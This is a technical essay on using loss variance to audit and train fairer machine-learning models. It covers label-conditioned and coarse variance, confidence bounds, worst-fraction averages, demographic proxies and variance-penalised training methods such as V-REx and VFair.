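The variance of log loss is most useful when the predicted probability itself affects people. If a bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, raising a creditworthy applicant's predicted probability of repayment from 0.20 to 0.45 could save the applicant money. The same change wouldn't help if the bank only approves or refuses loans and both probabilities fall below its cutoff.

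### Comparing people with the same outcome

The lender may not want equal losses for everyone in the first place. Khani and colleagues point out that refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it could do more harm than lending to someone who defaults. Ordinary loss variance treats both kinds of applicant as one population and rewards a model for bringing their losses together. They suggest conditioning the variance on the true label, which here means whether the applicant repays. The developer computes the variance separately for each label $y$ and averages the results, weighted by how common each label is:

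$$\sum_y P(y)\,\mathrm{Var}[\ell \mid y] .$$

By the law of total variance, conditioning on the label removes the part of the loss variance that comes from differences in average loss between labels. Suppose 80% of applicants repay, each with a loss of 0.2, and 20% default, each with a loss of 0.9. The ordinary variance is 0.078, and making predictions worse for people who repay could reduce a penalty on it. The label-conditioned variance is zero, so the penalty is also zero.

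Conditioning on the label also removes the chance variance in the log-loss formula. If a model predicts a 0.9 probability of repayment for everyone, all those who repay have a loss of 0.105 and all those who default have a loss of 2.303, so the loss does not vary within either label. In a real model, the remaining variance comes from differences in the predictions for people with the same outcome. Khani and colleagues used log loss conditioned on the label in their training experiments, so they largely avoided penalising correct but uncertain predictions.

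However, label-conditioned variance misses gaps between groups that come only from differences in how often each label occurs. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, write a classifier's overall error rate as the sum of its error rates for each label, weighted by the frequency of the label. Average loss can be written the same way. In the lending example, suppose two-thirds of applicants belong to a group in which 10% default, and the rest to a group in which 40% do. The first group's average loss is 0.27 and the second's is 0.48. The gap of 0.21 is the difference in default rates, 0.3, multiplied by the difference in loss between defaulters and others, 0.7, yet label-conditioned variance is still zero. The same problem arises with the two groups that repay 100% and 80% of the time, because their gap of 0.44 in log loss comes entirely from their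 different repayment rates.

Fairness researchers have separate standards for these two kinds of gap. Equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, while accuracy parity requires equal overall error rates. A classifier can meet the first and fail the second when label rates differ between groups. Label-conditioned variance therefore suits someone who thinks it fair to treat people with the same outcome alike, but not someone who objects to one group having a higher overall error rate.

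Averaging the variance over labels can also hide high variance within a rare label. If 5% of applicants default and the label-conditioned variance is 0.04, all of it may come from the defaulters, whose own variance would then be 0.8. Reporting the variance for each label avoids this and requires no extra data.

### Using the attributes that are recorded

A lender might know applicants' age and sex but not their race. Khani and colleagues' coarse loss variance uses such partial information. It replaces each person's loss with the average loss of everyone who has the same combination of recorded attributes, and then takes the variance. If combination $a$ has size $p_a$ and average loss $\bar{\ell}_a$,

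$$\text{coarse loss variance} = \sum_a p_a(\bar{\ell}_a - \mu)^2 .$$

This is the between-group part of the loss variance for the recorded combinations. Unlike a high loss variance, a high value is therefore evidence of gaps between groups that someone can name. The ceiling applies with the coarse standard deviation in place of $\sigma$, but only to groups defined by the recorded attributes. If the loss standard deviation is 0.30 and the coarse one is 0.05, the average loss of a 10% group defined by age and sex can exceed the population average by at most 0.15. For any other 10% group, the limit is 0.90.

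In Khani and colleagues' toy population, which varies in colour, height and hat-wearing, the coarse loss variance for colour and height is zero, so it doesn't show that the model does badly on hat-wearers. The ordinary loss variance is 0.25, but it doesn't show this either, because losses of 0 or 1 that average 0.5 always have that variance.

Coarse loss variance is also harder to estimate. With $T$ combinations of attributes and $n$ examples, Khani and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks like $\sqrt{T/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{1/n}$ for ordinary loss variance. Two attributes with 20 values each make 400 combinations. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.2 and 0.01, and the auditor would need 400 times as many examples to bring the first bound down to 0.01.

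Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the variance of measured performance across groups overstates the true variance, on average, by the average sampling variance of the group measurements. Suppose 10,000 people are spread evenly over 400 groups, 25 in each, and the true error rate is 10% in every group. Each measured rate has a sampling variance of $0.09/25 = 0.0036$, so the auditor should expect a standard deviation of about 0.06 across groups that do not differ at all. Real groups are often smaller. In the Adult income dataset, a common fairness benchmark, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain one person.

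Lum and colleagues subtract the expected sampling noise. They make a second correction when they estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, because resampling adds its own noise. On the Adult data, the uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant disparities, but the corrected one did not. An auditor who skips the correction may order a model retrained to fix a gap that came from small samples, possibly making the model less accurate for everyone.

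Some methods give each recorded group the same weight regardless of its size. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) defines its group variance this way. If a 1% minority has an average loss 0.4 above the majority's, coarse loss variance is 0.0016 and the equally weighted version is 0.04. Equal weights make a small group's disadvantage easier to see, but they also give the group whose average is least certain as much weight as any other.

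### Variance across known environments

Equal weights also appear in a method that readers can easily mistake for a loss variance penalty. Variance Risk Extrapolation (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, starts from training data collected in several known environments, such as different hospitals or years. The method computes the average loss $R_e$ in each of the $m$ environments and minimises

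$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m) ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Differences between examples in the same environment do not count. A developer who doesn't know which example came from which environment can't compute the penalty.

Fairness research usually treats equal loss across groups as the goal, whereas Krueger and colleagues use it to find patterns that hold everywhere, so that a model works in new environments. In one of their tests, a model classifies red and green handwritten digits as low or high. Colour predicts the class with about 80% accuracy in one training environment and 90% in the other, but the relationship reverses in the test environment. Shape predicts it with 75% accuracy in all three. A model trained with ERM relies on colour and gets 87.4% right in training but 17.1% in the test. A model that uses colour has different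 losses in the two training environments, so the V-REx penalty pushes it towards shape. The model trained with V-REx gets 71.5% right in training and 68.7% in the test.

That success depends on choosing the settings well. When Krueger and colleagues chose them using only the training environments on DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks, V-REx did about as well as ERM. On that suite's version of the coloured digits, V-REx scored 52.1% and ERM scored 52.0%.

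*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance with the standard deviation, which makes the strength of the penalty easier to interpret. In the paper's analysis, this strength corresponds to how far the mix of environments may shift from the training mix. The method also needs a known environment for every example.

Averaging within environments removes much of the random variation between individual examples, but not differences in how predictable the environments are. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx cannot distinguish underfitting from inherent noise in the data, and it performed poorly in their simulations with unequal noise across environments. For example, if one hospital's outcomes are harder to predict from its records, the penalty can worsen predictions at the other hospitals until the losses match.

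## Measuring the variance on held-out data

Once an auditor has chosen a loss, computing its variance takes a few lines of code. Turning the variance into a limit on the worst-group loss takes more care. The auditor has only a sample of the population, and the multiplier for small groups also multiplies any error in the estimate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the loss on every example in a dataset that the developer did not use for training. On examples it has already seen, a model can have almost no loss and therefore almost no variance.
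2. Make sure the loss has a known maximum.
3. Calculate the average loss and the loss standard deviation.
4. Decide the smallest group size that matters.
5. Report an upper limit on the average loss of any group of at least that size, including the uncertainty from sampling.

For the second step, an auditor who cannot restrict the model's predicted probabilities can instead clip the losses, counting every loss above a cap as equal to the cap. The guarantee then covers only the clipped loss, and clipping hides the extreme errors a badly served group may suffer. The auditor cannot use the highest loss in the sample in place of a known maximum, because someone outside the sample may have a higher loss.

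In the fourth step, the auditor can base the group size on a known group. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses 5% for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, because the smallest racial group among those aged 50 or over made up that share. If the audit data don't contain such a figure, the auditor can take it from a census.

### The margin of error

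Maurer and Pontil proved a confidence bound for the standard deviation of losses between 0 and 1. Write $\sigma$ for the population's loss standard deviation, and $\hat\sigma$ for the one measured on $n$ independent examples, with $n-1$ instead of $n$ in the denominator of the variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\sigma - \sigma| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}} .$$

For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{7.38/9999}$, or about 0.027. If the auditor measures the running example's standard deviation of 0.196, the true value is between 0.168 and 0.223 with 95% confidence.

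The average loss is also an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives it a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, about 0.014 here. The auditor needs only the upper end of each interval, and can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each. This leaves the margins at 0.027 and 0.014, and both upper limits hold together with 95% confidence. The limit for a group of size $p$ is then

$$\hat\mu + 0.014 + (\hat\sigma + 0.027)\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} ,$$

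where $\hat\mu$ is the measured average loss. For a 10% group the multiplier is 3, so the error in the standard deviation alone adds 0.081 to the limit, and for a 1% group it adds 0.27. Because the margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, bringing that 0.27 down to 0.027 would take about 99 times as many examples, or nearly a million.

The margins also scale with the maximum loss. If log loss can reach 4.6, the margin for the standard deviation is 0.125, and the corresponding margin for a 10% group is 0.375. An auditor who uses the same data to choose among twenty models needs a bound that holds for all twenty, which raises the standard deviation's margin from 0.027 to 0.037 for losses between 0 and 1.

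The examples must be independent, too. Ten thousand recordings from 500 speakers contain less information than one recording from each of 10,000 speakers. The auditor can average each speaker's losses and set $n$ to 500, but the margin is then 0.12.

Maurer and Pontil's margin is the same however the losses are distributed, which makes it wider than necessary. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025) narrows the interval by also estimating how much the squared distances from the mean vary. In the running example, this method would put the upper limit for the standard deviation roughly 0.008 above the measured value, instead of 0.027. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also got narrower intervals in simulations with three distributions, and they have published their code.

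They also give a version that stays valid however often someone checks it. An auditor can therefore recompute the variance each week after launch and stop as soon as the result is clear. But this version assumes a constant mean and variance, so it does not cover a model whose performance is drifting.

### Finding the largest weighted discrepancy by sorting

With the individual losses, an auditor can also estimate the maximum weighted loss discrepancy (MWLD) directly. Khani and colleagues showed that sorting the $n$ examples by loss leaves only about $2n$ groups to check. For 10,000 examples, that means checking about 20,000 groups instead of all $2^{10{,}000}$ subsets.

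All groups of 500 examples have the same weight, so the one with the highest average loss has the largest weighted discrepancy above the mean. That group consists of the 500 examples with the highest losses, because swapping a member for an excluded example with a higher loss would raise the average. Likewise, the 500 examples with the lowest losses form the group furthest below the mean. For each possible size, the auditor therefore needs to check only the group with the highest losses and the group with the lowest.

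Sorting takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations. A running total then gives the average of each slice in one step, so the computation is practical even with a million examples.

In the running example, only two cuts matter, after the top 5% and after the top 20%.

| Slice | Distance from average loss | Weighted by $\sqrt{p}$ | Weighted by $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.036 |
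| Top 20% | 0.340 | 0.152 | 0.068 |
| Bottom 80% | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.068 |
| Bottom 95% | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.036 |

With square-root weights, the top 5% has the largest discrepancy. With weights proportional to size, the top 20% and the remaining 80% tie for the largest. So the group the algorithm finds depends on the auditor's choice of weights. Khani and colleagues also found on real data that weighting small groups more heavily led the algorithm to find smaller groups.

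Computing the answer for a sample is easier than knowing it for the population. Khani and colleagues' Theorem 1 guarantees an error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{C\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{2+2/k}} ,$$

where $C$ is a constant and the weights are $p^k$. For square-root weights, $k = 1/2$ and the exponent is 6, so halving the error takes 64 times as many examples. For $k=1$ the exponent is 4 and the factor is 16. Halving the margin for the standard deviation takes only four times as many.

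The constants in the proof make the guarantee very weak at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 examples, square-root weights and 95% confidence, the guarantee allows an error of 0.63, although this MWLD can never exceed 0.5. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 640 million examples.

The true error is probably much smaller. For $k=1$, MWLD is half the average absolute distance of the losses from their mean, and the error in estimating that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, much faster than the theorem suggests. For square-root weights, MWLD is never larger than the standard deviation, so an auditor who needs a guaranteed upper limit can use 0.223 for both, without the theorem.

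### The worst-fraction average gives a tighter limit

MWLD is a weighted difference, which is awkward to explain to anyone outside the field. An auditor with a sorted list of losses can report something simpler, such as the average loss of the worst-served 10%. No group of that size can have a higher average, and neither can a larger group, because it would have to include people with lower losses. The average over the worst-served fraction, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), is therefore exactly the worst-group loss when the groups considered are all those of at least that size.

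It can also be written as

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\bigr]\right\} ,$$

where the best $\eta$ is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. For the worst 10% in the running example, $\eta$ is 0.4. Only the 5% with a loss of 0.9 exceed it, each by 0.5, so the result is $0.4 + 0.05\times0.5/0.1 = 0.65$.

*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) gives a confidence bound for this average that is easy to interpret. Let $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is 0.0122 for 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$. The auditor assumes that the sample missed people with the maximum loss who make up 1.22% of the population, and puts them in the worst tenth in place of an equal number of people with the lowest losses there. In the example, this replaces losses of 0.4 with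 losses of 1 for 1.22% of the population, and raises the average of the worst tenth from 0.65 to 0.72.

The next table compares the two measures for the running example, using Maurer and Pontil's margin for the standard deviation. Each limit holds with 95% confidence.

| Smallest group size | Ceiling from mean and standard deviation | Upper limit with sampling error | Worst-fraction average | Upper limit with sampling error |
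|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.381 | 0.421 | 0.270 | 0.292 |
| 10% | 0.772 | 0.867 | 0.650 | 0.723 |
| 5% | 1.04 | 1.17 | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| 1% | 2.13 | 2.42 | 0.900 | 1 |

For groups that make up 10% of the data, the worst-fraction average is lower than the variance ceiling, even when sampling error is added only to the average. For 1% groups, neither method can rule out the maximum loss. Pariente and Indelman's bound gives no information about groups smaller than $\epsilon$, because the sample could have missed a group that small in which every member has the maximum loss.

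Within each method, the limits for all group sizes hold at once, so an auditor could choose the size after seeing the results without invalidating the statistics. Choosing it beforehand prevents the auditor from picking a size because it makes the model look good.

We can also start with the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest group size for which the worst-fraction average is no higher. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. If the highest acceptable loss is 0.5, the worst-fraction average in the running example is acceptable for groups of about 21% or more. The variance ceiling would certify only groups above 28%.

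An auditor who has the individual losses should therefore report the worst-fraction average as the main result. The variance is still useful if the auditor has access only to published summaries or cannot pool the individual losses. For example, several hospitals can each share their number of patients, the sum of the losses and the sum of the squared losses. These totals give the exact mean and variance across all patients, whereas the worst tenth at each hospital doesn't determine the worst tenth overall. The variance is also worth reporting for a model trained with a variance penalty, to check that the reduction in variance carries over to new data.

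### Separating bad luck from bad service

Like the variance, the worst-fraction average is inflated by chance. Even if the losses in the running example varied only by chance, the worst tenth would still average 0.65.

Li and colleagues reduce this problem by considering only groups described by chosen attributes. These need not be demographic, and could include the length of a text or where someone took a photograph. The auditor trains a second model on one part of the held-out data to predict the loss from the attributes. On another part, the auditor averages the highest predicted losses and corrects for the second model's average error on those examples. The auditor then swaps the parts' roles and averages the results. The error bounds grow like $1/p$, so small groups remain hard to measure.

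In the warfarin data, which cover 4,788 patients, Li and colleagues used every available feature to define the groups. They compared linear regression with three other kinds of model. Linear regression did about as well as the others even for the worst 5% of patients, but for all four models the loss in this group was up to six times the average. The average loss alone would have supported choosing linear regression, the simplest model, without showing how poorly it could perform for some patients.

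In a second test, Li and colleagues checked whether the measure could predict later failures. They evaluated four models that classify land use from satellite images, using held-out images from before 2014. A model trained to perform consistently across environments had the lowest average loss, at 2.44, compared with 2.78 for a model based on CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. But the CLIP model did best on the worst-fraction average. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time and the other model 51%. For images from Africa, the region where the models did worst, the figures were 38% and 31%. The test covered only one dataset and four models, but the worst-fraction average identified the better model without using any later images.

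### Who is in the worst-served tenth?

Suppose the auditor reports that no group making up at least 10% of the population has an average loss above 0.72. This limit applies to an ethnic minority of that size, but the minority's average loss could be anywhere from 0.10, the lowest loss in the example, to 0.72. The auditor can inspect the examples with the highest losses, but without demographic records cannot tell whether a legally protected group is over-represented among them.

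Estimating the gap for a particular group requires some information about who belongs to it. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) calls fairness problems largely intractable without any demographic information or assumptions. One common substitute for recorded race is an estimate based on surnames and addresses, which the CFPB used in 2013 to look for racial disparities in car loans.

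Such estimates can mislead. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that when an auditor puts estimated race into a regression as a category, the result for each category mixes the effects of several groups. The paper recommends treating these regression tests as diagnostic, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) works directly with the estimated probabilities and tests this approach on the Adult income data, which records race, though the method does not use it. For the combination of racial differences that the data could measure best, the estimate was 0.034, with a standard error of 0.017, against 0.028 from the true records. The two values are close, but the estimate is only two standard errors from zero, so an auditor could barely rule out zero.

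Another approach combines separate datasets that share some variables, such as a company's records and a census. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) uses this approach to calculate bounds on unfairness. The bounds always contained the true values in its tests, but those tests covered few variables and only one kind of fairness measure.

Auditors often have group records for some people but not others. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how much the missing records change an audit's recommendation. The audits used four prediction tasks based on US census surveys, with 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed. Each audit recommended either ERM or one of four methods meant to improve on it. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from the methods, but used all the labels to evaluate the results.

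Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than an ordinary rerun did. With every label present, a new random seed, which also changed the sampled data, changed the recommendation 53.8% of the time.

With no labels, the rate was 60.2%, but two of the methods then produced the same model as ERM. Counting identical models only once reduced the rate to 43.7%. An auditor who compares models by loss variance should therefore repeat the comparison with new seeds and samples before treating a change in ranking as meaningful.

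These results show that the worst-off group is hard to identify even with complete data. The worst-off combination of race and sex differed between two ERM runs with different seeds in 58.4% of the comparison cases. Tomar also compared ERM with a method that sets separate decision cutoffs for each group. In cases where that method had narrowed a gap by race or sex but made things worse for some combination of the two, the worst-off combination differed 73.4% of the time. Tomar always used the full group records to measure the gaps, so the results do not show that an audit can do without them.

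Tomar proposes nine items that every fairness audit should disclose. An audit based on loss variance can provide some of them, such as the models compared, the selection rule and the variation between reruns. It cannot report the gaps between combinations of race and sex, or identify the worst-off combination and its accuracy. It also could not satisfy New York City's Local Law 144, which requires published bias audits of automated hiring tools to report results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by their combinations.

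## Adding the variance to the training objective

An audit can reveal uneven losses, but only a change to the model can reduce them. The simplest way to use loss variance in training is to add it to the average loss and minimise

$$J = \bar{\ell} + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\bar{\ell})^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ again sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike Maurer and Pontil's penalty, this one doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

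### The penalty as a set of weights

Most models learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training algorithm works out how a small change in the model's parameters would affect the loss on each example (the gradient, written $\nabla\ell_i$), and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. ERM uses the plain average of the examples' gradients. The gradient of the variance is

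$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar{\ell})(\nabla\ell_i-\nabla\bar{\ell}) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar{\ell})\,\nabla\ell_i .$$

The term with $\nabla\bar{\ell}$ drops out because the distances from the mean add up to zero. The gradient of the whole objective is therefore

$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\bigl[1+2\lambda(\ell_i-\bar{\ell})\bigr]\nabla\ell_i .$$

So training with the penalty amounts to ERM with a weight on each example, recomputed at every step. The weights average 1, and examples with above-average losses get weights above 1. In the running example, where the average loss is 0.185, $\lambda = 1$ gives a weight of 0.83 to the examples with a loss of 0.1, 1.43 to those with 0.4 and 2.43 to those with 0.9. The worst-served 5% then carry about 12% of the total weight.

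Malekmohammadi and Yu (2024), in *Semi-Variance Reduction for Fair Federated Learning*, derive the same weights for federated learning, in which many clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. They penalise the variance of the clients' average losses, so each client takes the place of an example in the formula.

### When training makes well-served examples worse

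If the average loss is 0.3, an example with a loss of 0.01 has a weight of 0.42 when $\lambda = 1$ and $-0.16$ when $\lambda = 2$. A negative weight reverses the example's gradient, so its contribution to the update moves the parameters towards a higher loss on that example. This happens to every example whose loss is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ below the average.

Suppose half the population has a loss of 0.01 and the other half 0.59, and training cannot lower the loss of the second half. With $\lambda = 2$, the objective is 0.468. It falls to 0.465 if the loss of the first half rises to 0.09, so training would make half the population worse off without helping anyone. With $\lambda = 1$, the same change would raise the objective.

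Malekmohammadi and Yu give the condition that keeps all weights positive:

$$\lambda < \frac{1}{2(\bar{\ell}-\ell_{\min})} ,$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss. For an average of 0.3 and a lowest loss of 0.01, the limit is 1.72. If losses cannot be negative, $\lambda < 1/(2\bar{\ell})$ is slightly stricter and doesn't require finding the lowest loss. The limit moves during training, because it rises as the average loss falls.

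The same problem arises in finance, where investors often score a portfolio by its expected return minus a multiple of the variance. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) shows that higher payoffs are sure to raise this score only within a certain range of payoffs, called its "domain of monotonicity". For example, if an investor subtracts half the variance, a coin toss that pays £0 or £2 scores 0.5, and one that pays £0 or £4 scores 0, even though the second pays at least as much whichever way the coin lands.

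Penalising the standard deviation instead of the variance changes the weight to $1 + k(\ell_i-\bar{\ell})/\sigma$, where $k$ is the strength of the penalty. With $k = 3$, the objective is exactly the ceiling on the average loss of a 10% group, but in the running example it gives a weight of $-0.30$ to the 80% of examples with a loss of 0.1. The weights in that example stay non-negative only up to $k = 2.3$, which corresponds to the ceiling for groups of about 16%.

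Positive weights below 1 can also leave well-served people worse off, because the model gives up some of their accuracy to improve other people's. Malekmohammadi and Yu call this suppression of the well-performing clients. Their alternative penalises only losses above the average. Every client with a below-average loss then has the same weight, $1-2\lambda m$, where $m$ is the average amount by which clients' losses exceed the mean, counting losses below the mean as zero. In the example with losses of 0.01 and 0.59, $m$ is 0.145, so the weight at $\lambda = 2$ is 0.42 instead of $-0.16$. It would still turn negative if $\lambda$ exceeded 3.45.

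### The pull towards a constant predictor

Keeping the weights positive doesn't prevent the model from becoming less informative. It can still reduce the chance part of the log-loss variance by making less confident predictions, as with the lender whose model cannot tell applicants apart. If $r$ is the true probability of repayment, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the best prediction $q$ as the solution of

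$$q = r - 2\lambda\,r(1-r)\ln\frac{q}{1-q} .$$

The best prediction is the true probability when $\lambda = 0$ and moves towards 0.5 as $\lambda$ grows. The table shows this for $r = 0.9$.

| $\lambda$ | Best prediction | Average log loss | Loss standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.659 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.418 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.481 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.569 | 0.105 |

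All applicants have the same expected loss in every row, so the falling standard deviation isn't an improvement in fairness. Squared error has the same problem to a lesser degree, with a best prediction of 0.79 at $\lambda = 1$.

Penalizing the variance never pushes the prediction all the way to 0.5 in this example, because the variance flattens as it approaches zero. Penalizing the standard deviation can, because the standard deviation doesn't flatten. If the true probability $r$ is above 0.5 and the standard deviation has weight $k$, the best prediction is $r - k\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, or 0.5 if that is higher. For $r = 0.9$, the best prediction is 0.6 at $k = 1$ and 0.5 from $k = 1.33$ upwards. When the average loss and the standard deviation have equal weight ($k = 1$), the best prediction is 0.5 for any true probability between about 0.15 and 0.85. A model is therefore especially likely to collapse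 to predicting 0.5 when the outcome is hard to predict.

Khani and colleagues' label-conditioned penalty removes this particular pull, because it leaves out the chance variance. The best prediction stays at 0.9.

The penalty can still discourage the model from giving different predictions to applicants with different chances of repaying. Suppose the model can distinguish the half of applicants who have a 0.9 chance of repaying from the half who have a 0.5 chance. Predicting these probabilities correctly gives an average log loss of 0.509 and a label-conditioned variance of 0.163, for a total of 0.673 at $\lambda = 1$. Predicting 0.7 for everyone lowers the total to 0.611, because the penalty is zero. The predictions that minimise the total lie in between, at about 0.79 and 0.62. With label conditioning, the penalty moves predictions towards the overall repayment rate instead of towards 0.5.

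Conditioning the variance on the label also changes which examples get negative weights. The weight becomes $1+2\lambda(\ell_i-\bar{\ell}_y)$, where $\bar{\ell}_y$ is the average loss among people with the same outcome. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 for people who repay, 0.9 for defaulters, and 0.34 overall. A defaulter with a loss of 0.5 is worse served than most applicants. With $\lambda = 1$, ordinary variance would give this person a weight of 1.32, but the label-conditioned version gives 0.2. With $\lambda = 2$, the label-conditioned weight falls to $-0.6$. A developer who uses label conditioning therefore has to check the limit on $\lambda$ separately for each label.

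### How VFair keeps the average loss low

VFair, the method of Wang and colleagues, reverses the priorities of the simple penalty. It reduces the standard deviation $\sigma$ only among models whose average loss $\mu$ is close to the minimum. Nobody knows that minimum before training, and finding every model that reaches it would be very expensive. VFair instead adjusts the balance between the two goals at each step. It moves the parameters along

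$$-(c\,\nabla\mu + \nabla\sigma) ,$$

where $c$ is the weight of the average loss. Two lower limits determine $c$.

One limit concerns conflicts between the gradients. If reducing the standard deviation would raise the average loss, $c$ has to be large enough to compensate. VFair requires

$$c \ge 1 - \frac{\nabla\mu\cdot\nabla\sigma}{\lVert\nabla\mu\rVert^2} ,$$

which makes the combined gradient at least as long in the direction of $\nabla\mu$ as the ERM gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters, $\nabla\mu = (1, 0)$ and $\nabla\sigma = (-2, 1)$. With $c = 1$, the sum is $(-1, 1)$, and a step against it would increase the average loss. The limit requires $c = 3$, which gives $(1, 1)$. The step then reduces the average loss as fast as ERM would, and the part of $\nabla\sigma$ that does not affect the average loss is still there. This holds for small steps and exact gradients. A gradient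 estimated from a few examples can be wrong, so the average loss may still rise occasionally.

The other limit prevents negative weights. Wang and colleagues show that the combined gradient gives example $i$ a weight of $c + (\ell_i-\mu)/\sigma$. If no loss is negative, every weight is non-negative when $c \ge \mu/\sigma$. (The last inequality in their derivation is reversed, but the condition is still sufficient.) When $c$ equals this limit, the weight simplifies to $\ell_i/\sigma$, so each example's weight is proportional to its loss. In the running example, the examples with a loss of 0.9 get nine times the weight of those with a loss of 0.1.

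This limit also works against collapse. When the model predicts close to 0.5 for every example, the average log loss is about 0.69 and the standard deviation is tiny. If the standard deviation is 0.01, $c$ has to be at least 69, so almost the whole step goes towards lowering the average loss.

VFair does the following for each small batch of training examples:

1. Compute the losses in the batch.
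2. Update a moving average of the loss, with 99% of the old value and 1% of the batch's average.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the batch's losses around that moving average.
4. Compute the gradients of the average loss and of the standard deviation.
5. Set $c$ to the larger of the two limits.
6. Move the parameters.

The moving average matters because a small batch can contain mostly easy or mostly hard examples. The examples in a hard batch would look about average if they were compared only with each other. In the published algorithm, the moving average starts at zero, so it is too low at first. If the true average loss stayed constant, the moving average would reach 63% of it after 100 steps and 95% after about 300.

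Computing two gradients roughly doubles the training time. On a dataset of law students, VFair took 677.6 seconds and ERM took 349.4.

For each method they compared, Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint whose average training loss was closest to that of a fully trained ERM model. Someone who uses VFair's update rule without this selection step has less assurance that the average loss will stay close to ERM's.

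### What happens when the weight is fixed

Wang and colleagues tested how much each limit contributes. In one version they fixed $c$ at 1, weighting the average loss and the standard deviation equally throughout training. The table shows classification accuracy in per cent. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the model predicts who will reoffend. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities.

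| Dataset | $c$ fixed at 1 | Only the limit on negative weights | Only the limit on gradient conflict | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Law School | 84.4 | 85.4 | 45.4 | 85.4 |
| COMPAS | 55.2 | 64.3 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| CelebA | 92.0 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.4 |

On COMPAS, the fixed weight led to a near-constant predictor with 55.2% accuracy. This fits the calculation for equal weights. Reoffending is hard to predict, and if most of the true probabilities lie between 0.15 and 0.85, the objective favours predictions close to 0.5. Accuracy hardly changed on the other datasets, which are easier.

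The loss variance on COMPAS was close to zero, but accuracy still differed between groups. The gap between the best and worst groups was 10.5 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the full version of VFair. Accuracy in the worst group fell from 63.9% to 49.9%. When all predictions are close to 0.5, tiny differences determine which class is predicted.

The limit on gradient conflict alone did not prevent failure on Law School. Accuracy averaged 45.4% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, as one might expect if some runs ended just above 0.5 and others just below. The limit on negative weights alone prevented this failure, but its accuracy on COMPAS was 2.5 points lower than with both limits.

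Collapse is harder to notice when the evaluation uses squared error. Wang and colleagues also trained models to predict these labels as numbers, 0 or 1. On Law School, the fixed weight reduced the largest gap between groups from 0.066 to 0.004, but the average squared error was 0.242, almost the 0.25 that a model gets by always predicting 0.5. The full version had an average squared error of 0.130. A fixed weight does not always cause collapse. On a dataset of crime rates in US communities, the average squared error was 0.406 with the fixed weight and 0.412 with both limits, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

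On COMPAS, replacing the standard deviation with the variance in VFair made prediction errors less variable, but it lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 63.5% and widened the largest accuracy gap from 6.3 to 8.7 points. A developer who chose the version with the lower measured variance would have picked the one that did worse on both accuracy and the gap.

### Networks that fit every training example

All these problems arise when training leaves some losses well above zero. Large neural networks can often fit every training example almost perfectly, and then the penalty has almost no effect. Suppose the average training loss is 0.001 and no loss exceeds 0.05. The variance is then below 0.00005, and with $\lambda = 1$ every weight lies between 0.998 and 1.098, so training with the penalty is practically the same as ERM. The losses on new data can still differ greatly between groups.

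Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues showed this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), even for a method that knows every example's group. The method, group DRO, trains the model to minimise the highest average loss among the recorded groups. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network can classify most images by their background and memorise the exceptions, but memorising them doesn't help it classify a new photograph of a waterbird on land.

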